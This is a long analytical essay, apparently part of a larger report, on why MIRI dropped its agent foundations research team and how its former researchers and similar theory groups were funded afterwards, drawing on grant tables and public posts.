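But MIRI's explanation is more believable because it made life harder for colleagues its leaders said they admired. Every potential funder of Garrabrant and Demski learned from it that the two men who had set up their team no longer expected the work to matter in time. Past donors also learned that MIRI would no longer pay for research they had supported. Blaming a tight budget would have been kinder, and it might have prompted somebody to offer money.

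Their earlier conduct also counts in their favour. In 2018 Soares wrote openly that money affected the secrecy policy. In 2020 he announced that MIRI's largest programme had failed, in the same update in which he thanked donors for a year of strong support.

A better test is to compare what the leaders said with how much money MIRI had when they said it.

| Date | What the leaders said or did about agent foundations | MIRI's net assets |
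|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Praised new theoretical results while giving up on the 2017 programme | $9.6 million |
| 2021 and 2022 | Kept the team but did not try to expand it | $29.6 million at the end of 2021, $23.8 million at the end of 2022 |
| January 2024 | Put research below policy and communications | $19.7 million |
| June 2024 | Ended their support for the team | About $17 million |
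| June 2026 | Announced large gifts and plans to hire, with no mention of reviving the team | About $26 million after the gifts |

The leaders' doubts did not rise and fall with MIRI's finances. Yudkowsky made some of his bleakest remarks in the year when MIRI's reserves were highest, and the leaders declined to expand the theory team when they could easily have afforded to. When money was plentiful again in 2026, MIRI wrote that it could hire more confidently and carry out ambitious plans, but it did not announce a return to agent foundations. The 2026 evidence is weaker than it looks, because the team had scattered by then and donors had been giving to a different kind of organisation.

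However, reserves were falling when the leaders put research below other work and when they later stopped paying for the team. Shrinking reserves might have affected the timing of these decisions, but cannot explain why the leaders had lost hope.

MIRI's leaders gave one sign that they had considered which work would be easier to fund. At the end of 2024, MIRI suggested that its new strategy might attract support more easily than its alignment research had, because the case for it was simpler and less technical. If MIRI already believed this when it dropped theory, it had a financial reason to do so, even with years of funding in reserve. But it wrote this six months after the team had left, and in the next paragraph it acknowledged that the new work might be harder to fund.

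MIRI also has a long record of abandoning its own plans. Yudkowsky and two co-founders started it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, believing that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this belief was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to the alignment problem. Between about 2006 and 2012 it concentrated on building communities interested in existential risk and rational thinking. In the 2024 update Bourgon wrote that MIRI should simply drop a strategy that turned out to be mistaken. Closing its best-known research programme for intellectual reasons was consistent with this history.

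MIRI's later summaries are less reliable than what its leaders wrote at the time. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* describes technical research as MIRI's main focus from 2000 until about 2022, which leaves out its years of community-building and its original aim. Someone who read only that summary could easily think that a single failure ended all of MIRI's alignment research at once.

### The researchers did not give up

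The people who lost hope were mainly Soares and Yudkowsky. They had great influence over what MIRI funded, but they did not speak for all its staff. A MIRI employee had surveyed the research staff in about 2021, and the five people who replied put the chance of a disastrous outcome from AI at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 per cent. Five answers are too few to represent the whole staff, but three of the five still saw about a 30 per cent chance of avoiding disaster.

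Demski meant to carry on with agent foundations even though MIRI was ending its support for his research. He wrote that several people inside MIRI, as well as others outside it, had told him it would be better to continue roughly what he had been doing than to switch to something else.

Demski did complain that MIRI's secret research had left him feeling burned out, and he thought secrecy slowed progress because researchers received so little feedback. Soares had defended secrecy in 2018 on the opposite ground, that people think more freely and move faster when they don't have to explain themselves. If Demski is right, some of the slowness that discouraged the leaders may have come from how they ran the research rather than from the subject. This explanation is less convincing for the agent foundations work that MIRI published, but according to the 2020 update, most of the research it was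 running alongside the 2017 programme was also private.

The leaders' loss of hope is also weaker evidence against agent foundations than it first appears. Yudkowsky had a low opinion of nearly all alignment research, so a donor who thinks better of the field has little reason to reject agent foundations in particular on his word. The leaders had misjudged research prospects before, and may have been too pessimistic this time. In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody working on the 2017 programme expected it to die soon, but within about two years he had given up on it. Bensinger's remark about agent foundations specifically is harder to discount, but nobody outside MIRI can check it without published reasons.

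Duncan Sabien's answers to potential donors around the 2025 fundraiser show that the work still had admirers on MIRI's staff. He called the team a slam dunk at the time, and wrote that it had produced a lot of good research and that many of its ideas had become basic to wider discussions of agency in AI. He contrasted this with a large research push in what he said was 2020 and 2021, which he thought had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. However, he was praising past work to people MIRI was asking for money.

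In *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, the organisation wrote that it still supported "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research", but did not name the researchers or their subject. Its middle projection for 2026 included $2.3 million for research, which had to cover most of its governance work.

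## What happened to the researchers who kept asking after June 2024

When the agent foundations team left MIRI, its members had to ask outside donors themselves to fund the same research agenda. Their requests are the closest thing to a test of the two main explanations. If donors had lost confidence in the work, the researchers should mostly have failed to get money. If only MIRI's leaders had lost confidence, someone else should have funded the work fairly soon. The result was mixed. The researchers struggled at first, one apparently won a large award in 2025, and three joined a new and very well-funded nonprofit during 2026.

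MIRI named only Scott Garrabrant when it announced the parting. He was the primary author of logical induction, the result that persuaded Open Philanthropy's outside reviewer in 2017. Abram Demski identified himself as a member when he wrote about losing his job. A third was probably Sam Eisenstat, a mathematician. According to MIRI's *Sam Eisenstat*, he worked on automatic construction of deep learning models at Google before moving to MIRI to study logical uncertainty and decision theory. There may have been others.

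### Demski's first months

Demski published *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* in August 2024, a little over a month after his job ended. He had applied for grants and looked for jobs but had secured nothing. He was mostly taking a break from worrying about money and going back to research, for the sake of his "sanity & happiness".

He planned to continue the tiling research, including the question of when people can justifiably trust an AI system. He also wanted to work more openly than he had at MIRI, by writing more for public forums and letting outsiders listen to his research calls.

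A month without an award is weak evidence about donors, since many funders take longer to decide. Demski's break is more informative because it shows that a researcher can apply for fewer grants while still believing in the work. Anyone counting his applications that autumn might have mistaken fatigue for a loss of confidence.

Demski also opened an account on Patreon, a website where supporters pledge monthly payments. He did not expect it to become his main income, but he would have liked that better than having to justify his work regularly in grant applications. One reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest level on offer, apparently $50 a month, to earn a salary. The reader was right. An average MIRI employee cost about $175,000 a year, so the sum is

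$175,000 ÷ ($50 × 12) ≈ 292 supporters.

Demski added a $500 level and somebody promptly took it, which reduced the number of supporters needed to about 29. Some readers were willing to give, and one who signed up wrote that they had learned a lot from his work. But a few dozen people paying $6,000 a year each is a lot to ask of a small research community.

Another reader suggested that he also apply through Manifund, a website for funding projects, so that American donors could make tax-deductible gifts. MIRI's donors had always been able to do this. A theorist who leaves a charity loses that advantage along with the salary, regardless of the quality of the research.

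Demski had no secured funding earlier, but he reported grants and donations in his 2026 project update. He found this money without changing his subject.

### What the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists two awards to the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), $165,000 for technical research and $79,000 for algorithm design. It does not name the people the money was for. Demski later taught for the network, so some of the money may have gone to former MIRI researchers, but that is only a guess. The announcement also lists $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program, presumably Sam Eisenstat's, given the name.

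Twelve assessors in three groups advised Jaan Tallinn on the 2025 round. Each assessor estimated how useful another dollar would be to each applicant, and how quickly that usefulness would fall as the applicant received more. The fund's software turned those estimates into recommendations for each group. It also simulated an extra assessor whose views were the average of everyone's. The table below combines AFFINE's two awards and shows how many years each sum would employ one researcher at MIRI's costs. It uses the earlier estimates of $175,000 for an average employee and $220,000 for a senior theorist.

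| Recipient | Main group | "Freedom" group | Simulated average assessor | Total | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFFINE | $43,000 | $161,000 | $40,000 | $244,000 | 1.1 to 1.4 |
| Eisenstat Research Program | $251,000 | $195,000 | $147,000 | $593,000 | 2.7 to 3.4 |
| Both | $294,000 | $356,000 | $187,000 | $837,000 | 3.8 to 4.8 |

The third group, which concentrated on fairness, recommended nothing for either.

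AFFINE's share was small for a group. If it covered three people equally, each received about $81,000, enough for roughly five months at MIRI's costs. An independent researcher in a cheaper city could make that last a year, but AFFINE's share could not have rebuilt the team.

Eisenstat's award was large for the round. Only 19 of the 88 listed entries received more, and many of those were organisations with a sizeable staff. He also had fairly broad support. The simulated assessor, whose choices reflect average opinion, allocated about 4 per cent of its money to his programme and about 1 per cent to AFFINE. The Survival and Flourishing Fund deliberately favours projects that excite at least one assessor, so an applicant can do well while most assessors are indifferent, but Eisenstat did not depend on a single enthusiast.

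Keeping three theorists employed from July 2024 to mid-2026 would have taken six researcher-years. The awards in this one round would cover 63 to 80 per cent of that, if all the money went to former team members. That would have been enough to keep some of them working, but the money arrived late and unevenly. Before the round ended, the fund had advanced AFFINE and Eisenstat $20,000 each, which at MIRI's costs would pay one researcher for about six weeks.

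The six assessors in the main group included Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, and Nate Soares, one of the two men who had lost hope in the team's work. The fund publishes only group totals, so their individual votes are unknown, as is whether they recused themselves from applications by former colleagues. Of the money the main group recommended, 0.3 per cent was for AFFINE and 1.7 per cent for Eisenstat. If Soares did vote, AFFINE's low figure might partly reflect the doubts that had ended the team's jobs at MIRI, which would make it a poor measure of independent opinion.

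MIRI also agreed to handle half of Eisenstat's award, or $296,500, while a charity called Ashgro handled the other half. This made MIRI the fiscal sponsor for a former theorist about a year after it had declined to sponsor the team. MIRI held $192,911 for the programme at the end of 2025, so the programme had used about $104,000 of MIRI's half if Tallinn had paid the full award by then and nobody else had contributed.

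This sponsorship makes the 2024 refusal look less like a rejection of the subject. Managing one researcher's grant takes little effort, and MIRI would have had no duty to find the next grant. Sponsoring a whole team with no secure income would have been a bigger commitment.

### The home that AFFINE did not become

In the comments on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, the adviser who was looking for a new fiscal sponsor expected sponsorship to work for most of the individuals. However, the adviser wrote that the team "has not cohered around a leadership structure or agenda yet". Another commenter doubted that the team should try to agree on an agenda, and preferred an umbrella organisation in which each person followed their own ideas. The adviser largely agreed.

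That may have been good advice for the research, but it made fundraising harder. Donors usually want to know who will run a team and what it will do. An umbrella organisation can describe its members, but it can't promise much about what they will produce together.

By 2026 AFFINE had turned mainly to teaching. It held a month-long seminar in the Czech Republic for thirty participants, with Demski among the mentors. The organisers told participants they were looking for ambitious theory, not problems on which anyone could make significant progress in a month. They argued that newcomers drift towards smaller, already well-defined problems because funders and the competition for status both reward work whose results are easy to see.

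This is a different explanation for low awards. A donor might think a theory could matter a great deal and still refuse to fund it, because the donor can't tell after a year whether the money was well spent. Open Philanthropy had the same difficulty in 2016, when it spent more than 100 hours on MIRI's agenda and remained unsure. However, AFFINE was seeking money for this kind of research, so it had a reason to blame donors' incentives instead of the work.

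After the seminar, AFFINE asked for donations on Manifund to pay its core team the minimum wage for two months while they planned the next one. It hoped to create and support research organisations in the long term, but it had not yet become the institution that the former MIRI researchers lacked.

### A new employer in 2026

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus founded a nonprofit called Resolution (originally Sequent) in June 2026. Timaeus applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to alignment. Resolution's founders include Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, and Daniel Murfet, who had given up a tenured post to work on alignment. They planned to use AI to automate much of the research and to look for stronger grounds for confidence in AI systems than testing alone provides.

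Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* announced that Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant had joined the team, along with Kaarel Hänni and Gillen. They would continue "in the spirit of the MIRI Agent Foundations team". Their first projects concern how minds form concepts, when one agent should trust another, and better foundations for game theory. They planned to recruit experienced researchers soon, and interns and junior researchers later.

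So at least three members of the old team were employed in their own field again about two years after losing their jobs. It is less clear how Garrabrant supported himself in between. The 2025 round lists nothing under his name, though AFFINE's money may have included some for him. He also may not have needed to apply quickly. If the "other compensation" MIRI reported for him in 2024 was severance, it roughly equaled the cost of a senior theorist for a year.

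Resolution could easily afford the new team. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands 160M commitment* (2026) reported that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had committed $160 million to the nonprofit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called this "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". The commitment is eleven times the total general support Open Philanthropy gave MIRI. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* promised salaries well above nonprofit and academic norms and specifically invited theorists to apply.

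The grant does not show that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, changed its mind about agent foundations. Even at $500,000 a year each, five researchers would cost $2.5 million a year, less than 2 per cent of the grant, so Coefficient Giving could have made the same commitment while thinking as little of agent foundations as its staff did in 2016. Neither it nor Resolution seems to have said which money pays the team. The grant does suggest that Coefficient Giving had no rule against supporting an organisation that hires such theorists, which weakens the claim that it would not fund their work.

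Resolution's founders, or whoever does its hiring, evidently valued the work. They are researchers interested in theory, and they chose it when they had a large budget. This is better evidence of outside demand than the grant itself, but one employer made all three hires, so they should count as only one favourable decision.

Gillen's announcement is also more cautious than a fundraising appeal would be. In it, Gillen concedes that agent foundations, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and considers efforts to delay or stop the race towards superintelligence a higher priority in general. Soares and Yudkowsky had given much the same reasons for ending their support, but Gillen disagreed with them about what to do next and still saw value in "continuing to chip away" at the knowledge alignment needs.

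The help AI could give had changed since 2024, and the team joined partly to use it to speed up their research, though Gillen was unsure how much it would help. Demski had reported that with Claude 4.8 he felt he could "just keep going and keep making progress". The organisers of AFFINE were more doubtful that AI would help with this kind of research, because they thought it was improving fastest at well-specified problems and much less at working out which questions to ask.

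Faster research improves a theory's chance of being finished before AGI only if the time it needs shrinks by a larger proportion than the forecast time to AGI. In the simple model applied earlier to MIRI's 2023 poll, a theory that needed 20 more years had a 21 per cent chance of being finished first, given an even chance of AGI within nine years. If AI halves the remaining work to ten years, but the time to an even chance of AGI also halves to four and a half, the theory's chance is still 21 per cent.

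### Doubt about the research, or nothing to fund

Donors may have been slow after June 2024 because they had a low opinion of agent foundations or because there was no organisation they could support. How quickly the team formed at Resolution favours the second explanation. Three researchers who had gone two years without a shared organisation were hired as a group once there was an employer with managers, office staff and a budget.

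Eisenstat's award suggests otherwise. He had no large organisation either, only a programme in his own name and two charities willing to hold the money, yet the assessors recommended more than twice as much for him as for AFFINE. AFFINE also had Ashgro to receive its money, so it was not missing the basic paperwork. The assessors may have thought more highly of Eisenstat's research, or found one person's plan easier to judge than a network's. AFFINE may also have asked for less, but the fund does not publish the amounts applicants request.

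These cases suggest that a lack of organisational structure caused much of the delay, and that donors' doubts limited how much they would pay to overcome it. An eager funder could have offered Garrabrant and Demski the money to start an organisation in July 2024, but no such offer is known. In that sense outside demand was weak or slow, which is some evidence that funders withdrew. But if withdrawal were the main explanation, we would expect most of the researchers who kept asking to have failed to get funding, and most did not fail.

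This episode doesn't support much broader conclusions. It concerns three known people, and one unusual hire or refusal would change the overall result. They also applied just after their former sponsors had publicly given up on the work, so donors were partly reacting to MIRI's judgment. Good Ventures was withdrawing from some causes in the same year.

Public posts are also a biased record. Demski described his difficulties because he needed money, while a colleague who received a private grant in July 2024 would have had no reason to tell anyone. The Long-Term Future Fund's unreported grants could also have supported a theorist.

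The largest known sums came from sources that had funded MIRI before. Tallinn had supported MIRI for years, and Coefficient Giving mainly directs the fortune that once paid most of MIRI's budget. Some supporters of the 2024 split had hoped that independence would instead attract donors who disliked MIRI's politics. The researchers also still risk losing their funding, because Resolution's leaders, like MIRI's before them, can decide to spend the money on something else.

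## What theory groups outside MIRI received

MIRI's leaders decided how much of the institute's money went to agent foundations, so we can't tell from MIRI's history what donors would have funded. Theorists elsewhere asked donors directly. If funding fell because Soares and Yudkowsky lost hope in the work, theorists who didn't depend on them should have kept their support. If donors had turned against this research, those theorists should have lost grants or been refused them.

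No other group matches MIRI's team exactly. The six below range from one that works on nearly the same questions to one that resembles MIRI's team mainly in proving theorems. Most of the sums come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which lists its recommended grants since 2019 in one table. A group missing from a round may not have applied.

### Six groups and one early grant

Dovetail, Alex Altair's research group, is the closest match. It tries to understand alignment problems by stating them formally, without experiments. In a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), a yearly survey of the field, Altair said the group averaged two full-time researchers that year. Dovetail first appears in the fund's table in 2026, with $19,000 from Jaan Tallinn and $1,000,000 from Dustin Moskovitz. At MIRI's costs of roughly $175,000 to $220,000 per researcher, that would employ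 about five people for a year.

Moskovitz's 2026 gift to MIRI came after the theorists had left, and Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution covered far more than theory. Dovetail does little except agent foundations, so the million dollars it received is the clearest sign that Moskovitz's money can reach the subject. The grant is weaker evidence of his own opinion of it, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on assessors to compare applicants. Altair probably didn't apply with Moskovitz in mind, since the fund had named only Tallinn as the funder when it invited applications.

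Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is also very close to MIRI's work. She wants a mathematical theory of agents that covers humans and the AI systems people hope to build, and defines what it means for one agent to be aligned with another. The agenda includes infra-Bayesianism, which MIRI counted among its own results in 2020, so Kosoy is not a fully independent case. The 2024 survey estimated that three people worked on the agenda and found $123,000 in publicly announced funding for 2023–4. In 2025 the fund recommended $140,000 for her laboratory, CORAL. The survey's 2025 edition again counted three people but added the UK AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving to the list of funders.

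John Wentworth works on natural abstractions. He hypothesizes that different minds learning about the same world will tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts, such as "tree". If so, people might be able to refer to a concept inside an AI system and trust that it means what they mean. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report lists $35,000 for Wentworth to test the hypothesis. Four years later, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $258,000 for Wentworth and $230,000 for a colleague, David Lorell. Their combined $488,000 was about fourteen times the 2021 grant. Neither is on the 2026 list, but they may not have needed to apply again, since that sum would pay two people for 13 to 17 months at MIRI's costs.

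Orthogonal had a more ambitious plan, which was to define a goal in mathematics so completely that even a computer with unlimited processing power would do what people want by pursuing it. It then hoped to design a practical AI system that came close enough to that ideal. The fund recommended $55,000 for Orthogonal in 2023 and has listed nothing for it since. The plan had its own entry in the 2024 survey but none among the theory agendas in 2025. Of the six, Orthogonal is the most likely to have lost its donors, though its researchers may have stopped asking for money or changed direction.

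The work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is further from agent foundations. Its theorists try to formalise explanations of neural networks' behaviour, partly to predict which rare inputs would make a network do something extreme. ARC was founded by Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's advisers in its 2016 review of MIRI. The fund recommended $2,179,000 for ARC in late 2022, $197,000 in 2024, and nothing in the next two rounds.

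That 91 per cent drop may not mean that a donor withdrew, because in 2022 ARC housed both its theory work and a team that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. The testing team received a separate $3,247,000 from the fund in early 2023 and later became the independent evaluator METR. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the 2022 grant paid for theory.

Iliad, the last of the six, runs conferences for mathematicians interested in alignment, so it covers agent foundations among other topics. In 2026 the fund recommended $20,000 for Iliad and offered up to $159,000 more if it raised money elsewhere.

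| Group | Closeness to agent foundations | Known support up to 2024 | Fund's 2025 round | Fund's 2026 round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dovetail | Nearly the same work | None in the fund's table | None listed | $1,019,000 |
| Kosoy's agenda | Very close | $123,000 (2023–4) | $140,000 | None listed |
| Wentworth and Lorell | Close | $35,000 (2021) | $488,000 | None listed |
| Orthogonal | Close | $55,000 (2023) | None listed | None listed |
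| Iliad | Mixed mathematics | None in the fund's table | None listed | $20,000, plus up to $159,000 |
| ARC | Theory of neural networks | $2,179,000 (2022), $197,000 (2024) | None listed | None listed |

Of the four groups closest to agent foundations, three received their largest known award in 2025 or 2026, which would be surprising if donors had generally turned against the subject. But none of the six won money from the fund in both years, so a theorist outside MIRI couldn't count on the same donor the following year.

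The dates also limit the comparison. Open Philanthropy's payments to MIRI ended after 2021, while the large awards to other theorists came three to five years later. Donors might have lost interest around 2022 and regained it by 2025.

One grant from this period suggests that Tallinn, at least, had not lost interest. In the first half of 2021 the fund recommended $898,000 of his money for Andrew Critch's work at the University of California, Berkeley. Critch had been a research fellow at MIRI, and his interests include logical uncertainty and games between programs that can read each other's code. The fund recommended nothing for MIRI's own research that year. But Critch helped set up the fund, so his grant is weak evidence of how an applicant without that connection would have done.

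People who get no money are harder to find. One commenter on the 2024 survey said they worked mainly on the foundations of game theory and were "funded by no one". The commenter did not say whether any donor had refused.

### What the yearly surveys count

The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a project of the consultancy Arb Research, is the third and latest edition of the survey. The reviewers divide the field into "agendas", meaning lines of research with similar methods or aims, and estimate how many full-time researchers each has. They rely on public information and are not specialists in most of what they cover. They spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and two hours in 2025. Coefficient Giving paid for the 2025 edition.

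The estimates are therefore rough. In 2024 the reviewers estimated that Dovetail had between one and ten researchers, until Altair told them it had two. For the 2025 edition they asked roughly fifty researchers to check the parts they knew best, but mistakes still got through. A reader from AE Studio, one of the companies covered, reported that the links to its three papers were correct but the listed titles did not belong to any real publication.

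The reviewers also admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that somebody can already write a paper about. So they probably undercount agent foundations more than other fields, because a theorist can spend a year looking for the right definition and publish nothing.

The categories changed too much between 2024 and 2025 to compare funding across the two years. In 2024 the reviewers gave Dovetail its own entry, alongside entries on causal models of agents and on agents made of smaller agents. In 2025 they grouped research more by type of solution and less by its best-known proponent, listing Altair, Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat under "Agent foundations" and giving tiling a separate entry. They also stopped collecting funding figures, according to the companion page *Methodology*, so there are no 2025 sums to set against those for 2024.

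For 2025 the survey estimated one to ten researchers on tiling, one to ten on natural abstractions and three on Kosoy's agenda, and gave no number for the general agent foundations entry. Those estimates total 5 to 23 people, some of whom may be counted twice, so the number of theorists could have halved or doubled since 2024 without the survey showing it.

The surveys are more useful for comparing fields within a single year. The *Theory* page credits those four entries with 30 papers and posts in 2025, just under 4 per cent of the roughly 800 links in the survey. Sparse coding, a single method for reading the internal states of neural networks, had 44. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* also estimates that 50 to 100 people were tracking concepts such as deception inside models, and that more than 100 were building filters and monitors for AI products.

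### Testing for dilution

*Methodology* roughly estimates that the field was growing by about 20 per cent a year. Kosoy's group apparently stayed at three people. At that growth rate, a group that stays the same size loses a sixth of its share of the field each year, even if no donor refuses it funding.

The same thing can happen to money, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund is the best place to look for it because its totals and individual awards are both public. The next table counts awards to Dovetail, CORAL, Wentworth, Lorell, Orthogonal, Iliad, Eisenstat and AFFINE as agent foundations funding. It leaves out ARC and any money that depended on matching donations. The 2024 total comes from the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

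| Main grant round | Total | Agent foundations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $19.86 million | $103,000 | 0.5 per cent |
| 2025 | $34.92 million | $1,465,000 | 4.2 per cent |
| 2026 | $63.64 million | $1,742,000 | 2.7 per cent |

Dilution appears between 2025 and 2026. Agent foundations received 19 per cent more money, but the fund gave out 82 per cent more in total, so the theorists' share fell by about a third. To keep the same share they would have needed

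0.042 × $63.64 million ≈ $2.67 million,

or about $930,000 more than they got. Someone who looked only at the share would conclude that the assessors had cooled on theory, when they had in fact recommended more money for it than ever.

Counting different groups changes the figures somewhat but not the direction. James Payor, who works on the mathematical foundations of software verification, received $202,000 in 2025 and $207,000 in 2026. If his research counts as agent foundations, the share still falls, from 4.8 to 3.1 per cent.

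The theorists' share rose eightfold between 2024 and 2025, so dilution can't explain anything that happened then. The 2024 figure is a single award to Eisenstat, made in the months after he and his colleagues left MIRI. Part of the 2025 increase therefore came from researchers MIRI used to pay who now had to apply for funding themselves.

In 2020 the fund recommended about $5.4 million in grants, including $883,000 (16 per cent) for MIRI. If MIRI spent between a tenth and a quarter of its money on theorists, the range used earlier, agent foundations received 1.6 to 4.1 per cent of the fund's money that year. The 2026 share falls within that range, and the dollar amount is at least eight times the 2020 figure. I found little sign of a lasting decline at this fund in either dollars or share.

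The 2023 figures are too incomplete to include. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reported $21.29 million for the second half of that year, but $9.62 million of this came through a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants. The fund's table doesn't seem to list the Lightspeed recipients, since the grants in it add up to only about $11.2 million. The only agent foundations award in the table is $55,000 to Orthogonal, but Lightspeed may have supported other theorists.

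This fund is also an imperfect stand-in for AI safety as a whole. It supports journalism, biosecurity and research on ageing as well, and it is much smaller than Coefficient Giving, whose $160 million commitment to Resolution exceeds all three rounds in the table combined. Any estimate of agent foundations' share of the whole field's funding would vary widely depending on how much of that commitment is assigned to Resolution's agent foundations team, which outsiders don't know.

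For comparison, MIRI's team probably used to cost between $0.5 million and $1.5 million a year. By 2025 this one fund was recommending an amount near the top of that range for agent foundations, though the money had to cover more people.

The fund's sources changed abruptly, however. In 2025 all $1,465,000 came from Tallinn. In 2026 he gave only $141,000, and Moskovitz gave the other $1,601,000. The likeliest explanation is that Moskovitz paid for many projects that Tallinn would otherwise have supported, not that Tallinn had nearly abandoned the subject, because the same thing happened to groups that have nothing to do with theory. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, received $754,000 from Tallinn in 2025, then $31,000 from Tallinn and $896,000 from Moskovitz in 2026.

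### Whether donors preferred theory about existing AI

Theory groups outside MIRI may have stayed funded because their work had moved closer to today's AI models. If so, donors were selective, and the funding these groups received is weak evidence of how MIRI's more abstract work would have fared.

Across the field, donors clearly did favour research on existing systems. For 2023–4, the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists $6,398,000 in announced funding for AI control, which looks for ways to use an AI model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. About nine people worked on it, against three on Kosoy's agenda, which gives

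Control: $6,398,000 ÷ 9 ≈ $711,000 per researcher

Kosoy's agenda: $123,000 ÷ 3 = $41,000 per researcher.

The true gap is probably less than seventeenfold. Three researchers could hardly have lived on $123,000 for the whole period, so the figure must leave out some of their support. Control research also costs more because it needs engineers and computing power. Even so, missing grants and higher costs seem unlikely to explain most of the difference.

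In the 2024 grant round, the fund's main group of assessors showed a similar preference. It recommended $343,000 for Timaeus, which studies how neural networks learn, and $142,000 for ARC, but nothing for Eisenstat's more abstract programme. A separate group of three assessors, who focused on freedom, recommended his entire $103,000. If the fund had relied only on the main group, it would have given agent foundations nothing that year.

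The preference was weaker afterwards. ARC's work is the closest of the six groups' to current AI models, yet ARC does not appear in the next two rounds, while Dovetail received a million dollars for work that Altair says existing models can't inform. Timaeus received only $70,000 in unconditional funding in 2025, less than a third of what the fund recommended for Wentworth. These awards are hard to explain if donors would pay only for theory about existing systems, but they depended heavily on who the assessors were.

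New public money followed the broader preference and went mainly to neighbouring mathematics, where an agent foundations researcher could earn a living by taking on related work. The UK government was among the main funders of Guaranteed Safe AI, an attempt to make AI systems supply proofs that their actions meet a formal safety standard. The 2024 survey lists more than $10 million in announced funding and 10 to 50 researchers for this work. Some of the money reached Kosoy through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British funder of high-risk research, but according to a note in the survey, the agency was paying for her work on Guaranteed Safe AI and so supported her own agenda only indirectly. The UK AI Security Institute also supports mathematicians who try to prove that a safety method would work given enough data and computing power.

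In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisers already preferred other research, but it still gave MIRI a first grant and later increased its support. Such a preference can explain a fall in funding only if it grew stronger or if the donors who didn't share it left. The grants to outside theorists fit a steadier pattern, in which most donors never paid for much agent foundations research and a few kept paying for some of it.

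### Why theorists think they struggle for support

Altair thinks agent foundations researchers have trouble explaining their field. People ask them which experiments they plan to run, and the conversation leaves both sides unsatisfied. In *Agent foundations*, Altair attributes this to the lack of a familiar category for work that studies something in the real world almost entirely with mathematics. Donors who judge it as science find no data, while others may see it as mathematics and wonder why a safety fund should pay for it.

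The sceptic who answered at length thought the problem was the subject itself. Many capable people had tried to explain agent foundations, and the sceptic found virtually every attempt unsatisfying. The sceptic asked why anyone in AI safety should give the work "any money or status" if it turned out to be an attractive branch of mathematics with no practical use. The sceptic did think it would be worth knowing which parts of a real mind's behaviour fit the theory of agents. People fit it in some ways and not in others, and the sceptic doubted that anyone could tell which without new observations.

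When another commenter listed great ideas that began as pure thought, the sceptic replied that those ideas lasted because scientists later tested them and threw out others that failed. That is a fair point about physics, but a donor can't use it to work out when the testing has to start. Einstein's early thought experiments would have looked just as untested to someone deciding whether to fund them.

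Other readers said they lacked a concrete example of agent foundations changing how someone builds or checks an AI system. Defenders point to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people or machines aim for it. They argue that early theoretical work on this problem helped later researchers recognise AI systems that had learned the wrong goal. Sceptics answer that the early work was mostly informal and owed little to theorems. If they are right, the example supports paying people to think carefully about future AI more than it supports funding mathematicians in particular.

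Some supporters distinguish between the field's branches when arguing for it. One agreed with Soares and Yudkowsky that the research MIRI had been funding probably wouldn't produce many useful results, but was optimistic about natural abstractions and the mathematics that Timaeus uses. A donor with that view could consistently have declined to support MIRI's team and paid Wentworth. The outside grants are therefore better evidence that donors would fund some kind of theory than that they would have funded tiling.

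Time is a further obstacle. The game theorist without funding reported that the most common criticism was that the usual approach to AI would reach superintelligence first. Kosoy disputed part of this premise in a note to the 2024 survey, where she doubted that plain foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, would transform the world. If they did, she expected the reason to be that they were implicitly doing reinforcement learning, that is, using rewards to learn which actions work best. Her theory is about agents that learn in roughly that way, so on her view progress in AI could make the theory more relevant. A donor who expects the decisive AI systems within a few years might accept this and still doubt that three people can finish the theory in time.

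Altair suggests making up for the shortage of time by adding researchers, and that if agent foundations had as many as cosmology or nuclear physics, they might together learn enough about agents to steer towards a good future. That would take hundreds of times the field's current funding, and donors have mostly been willing to pay for two or three theorists at once.
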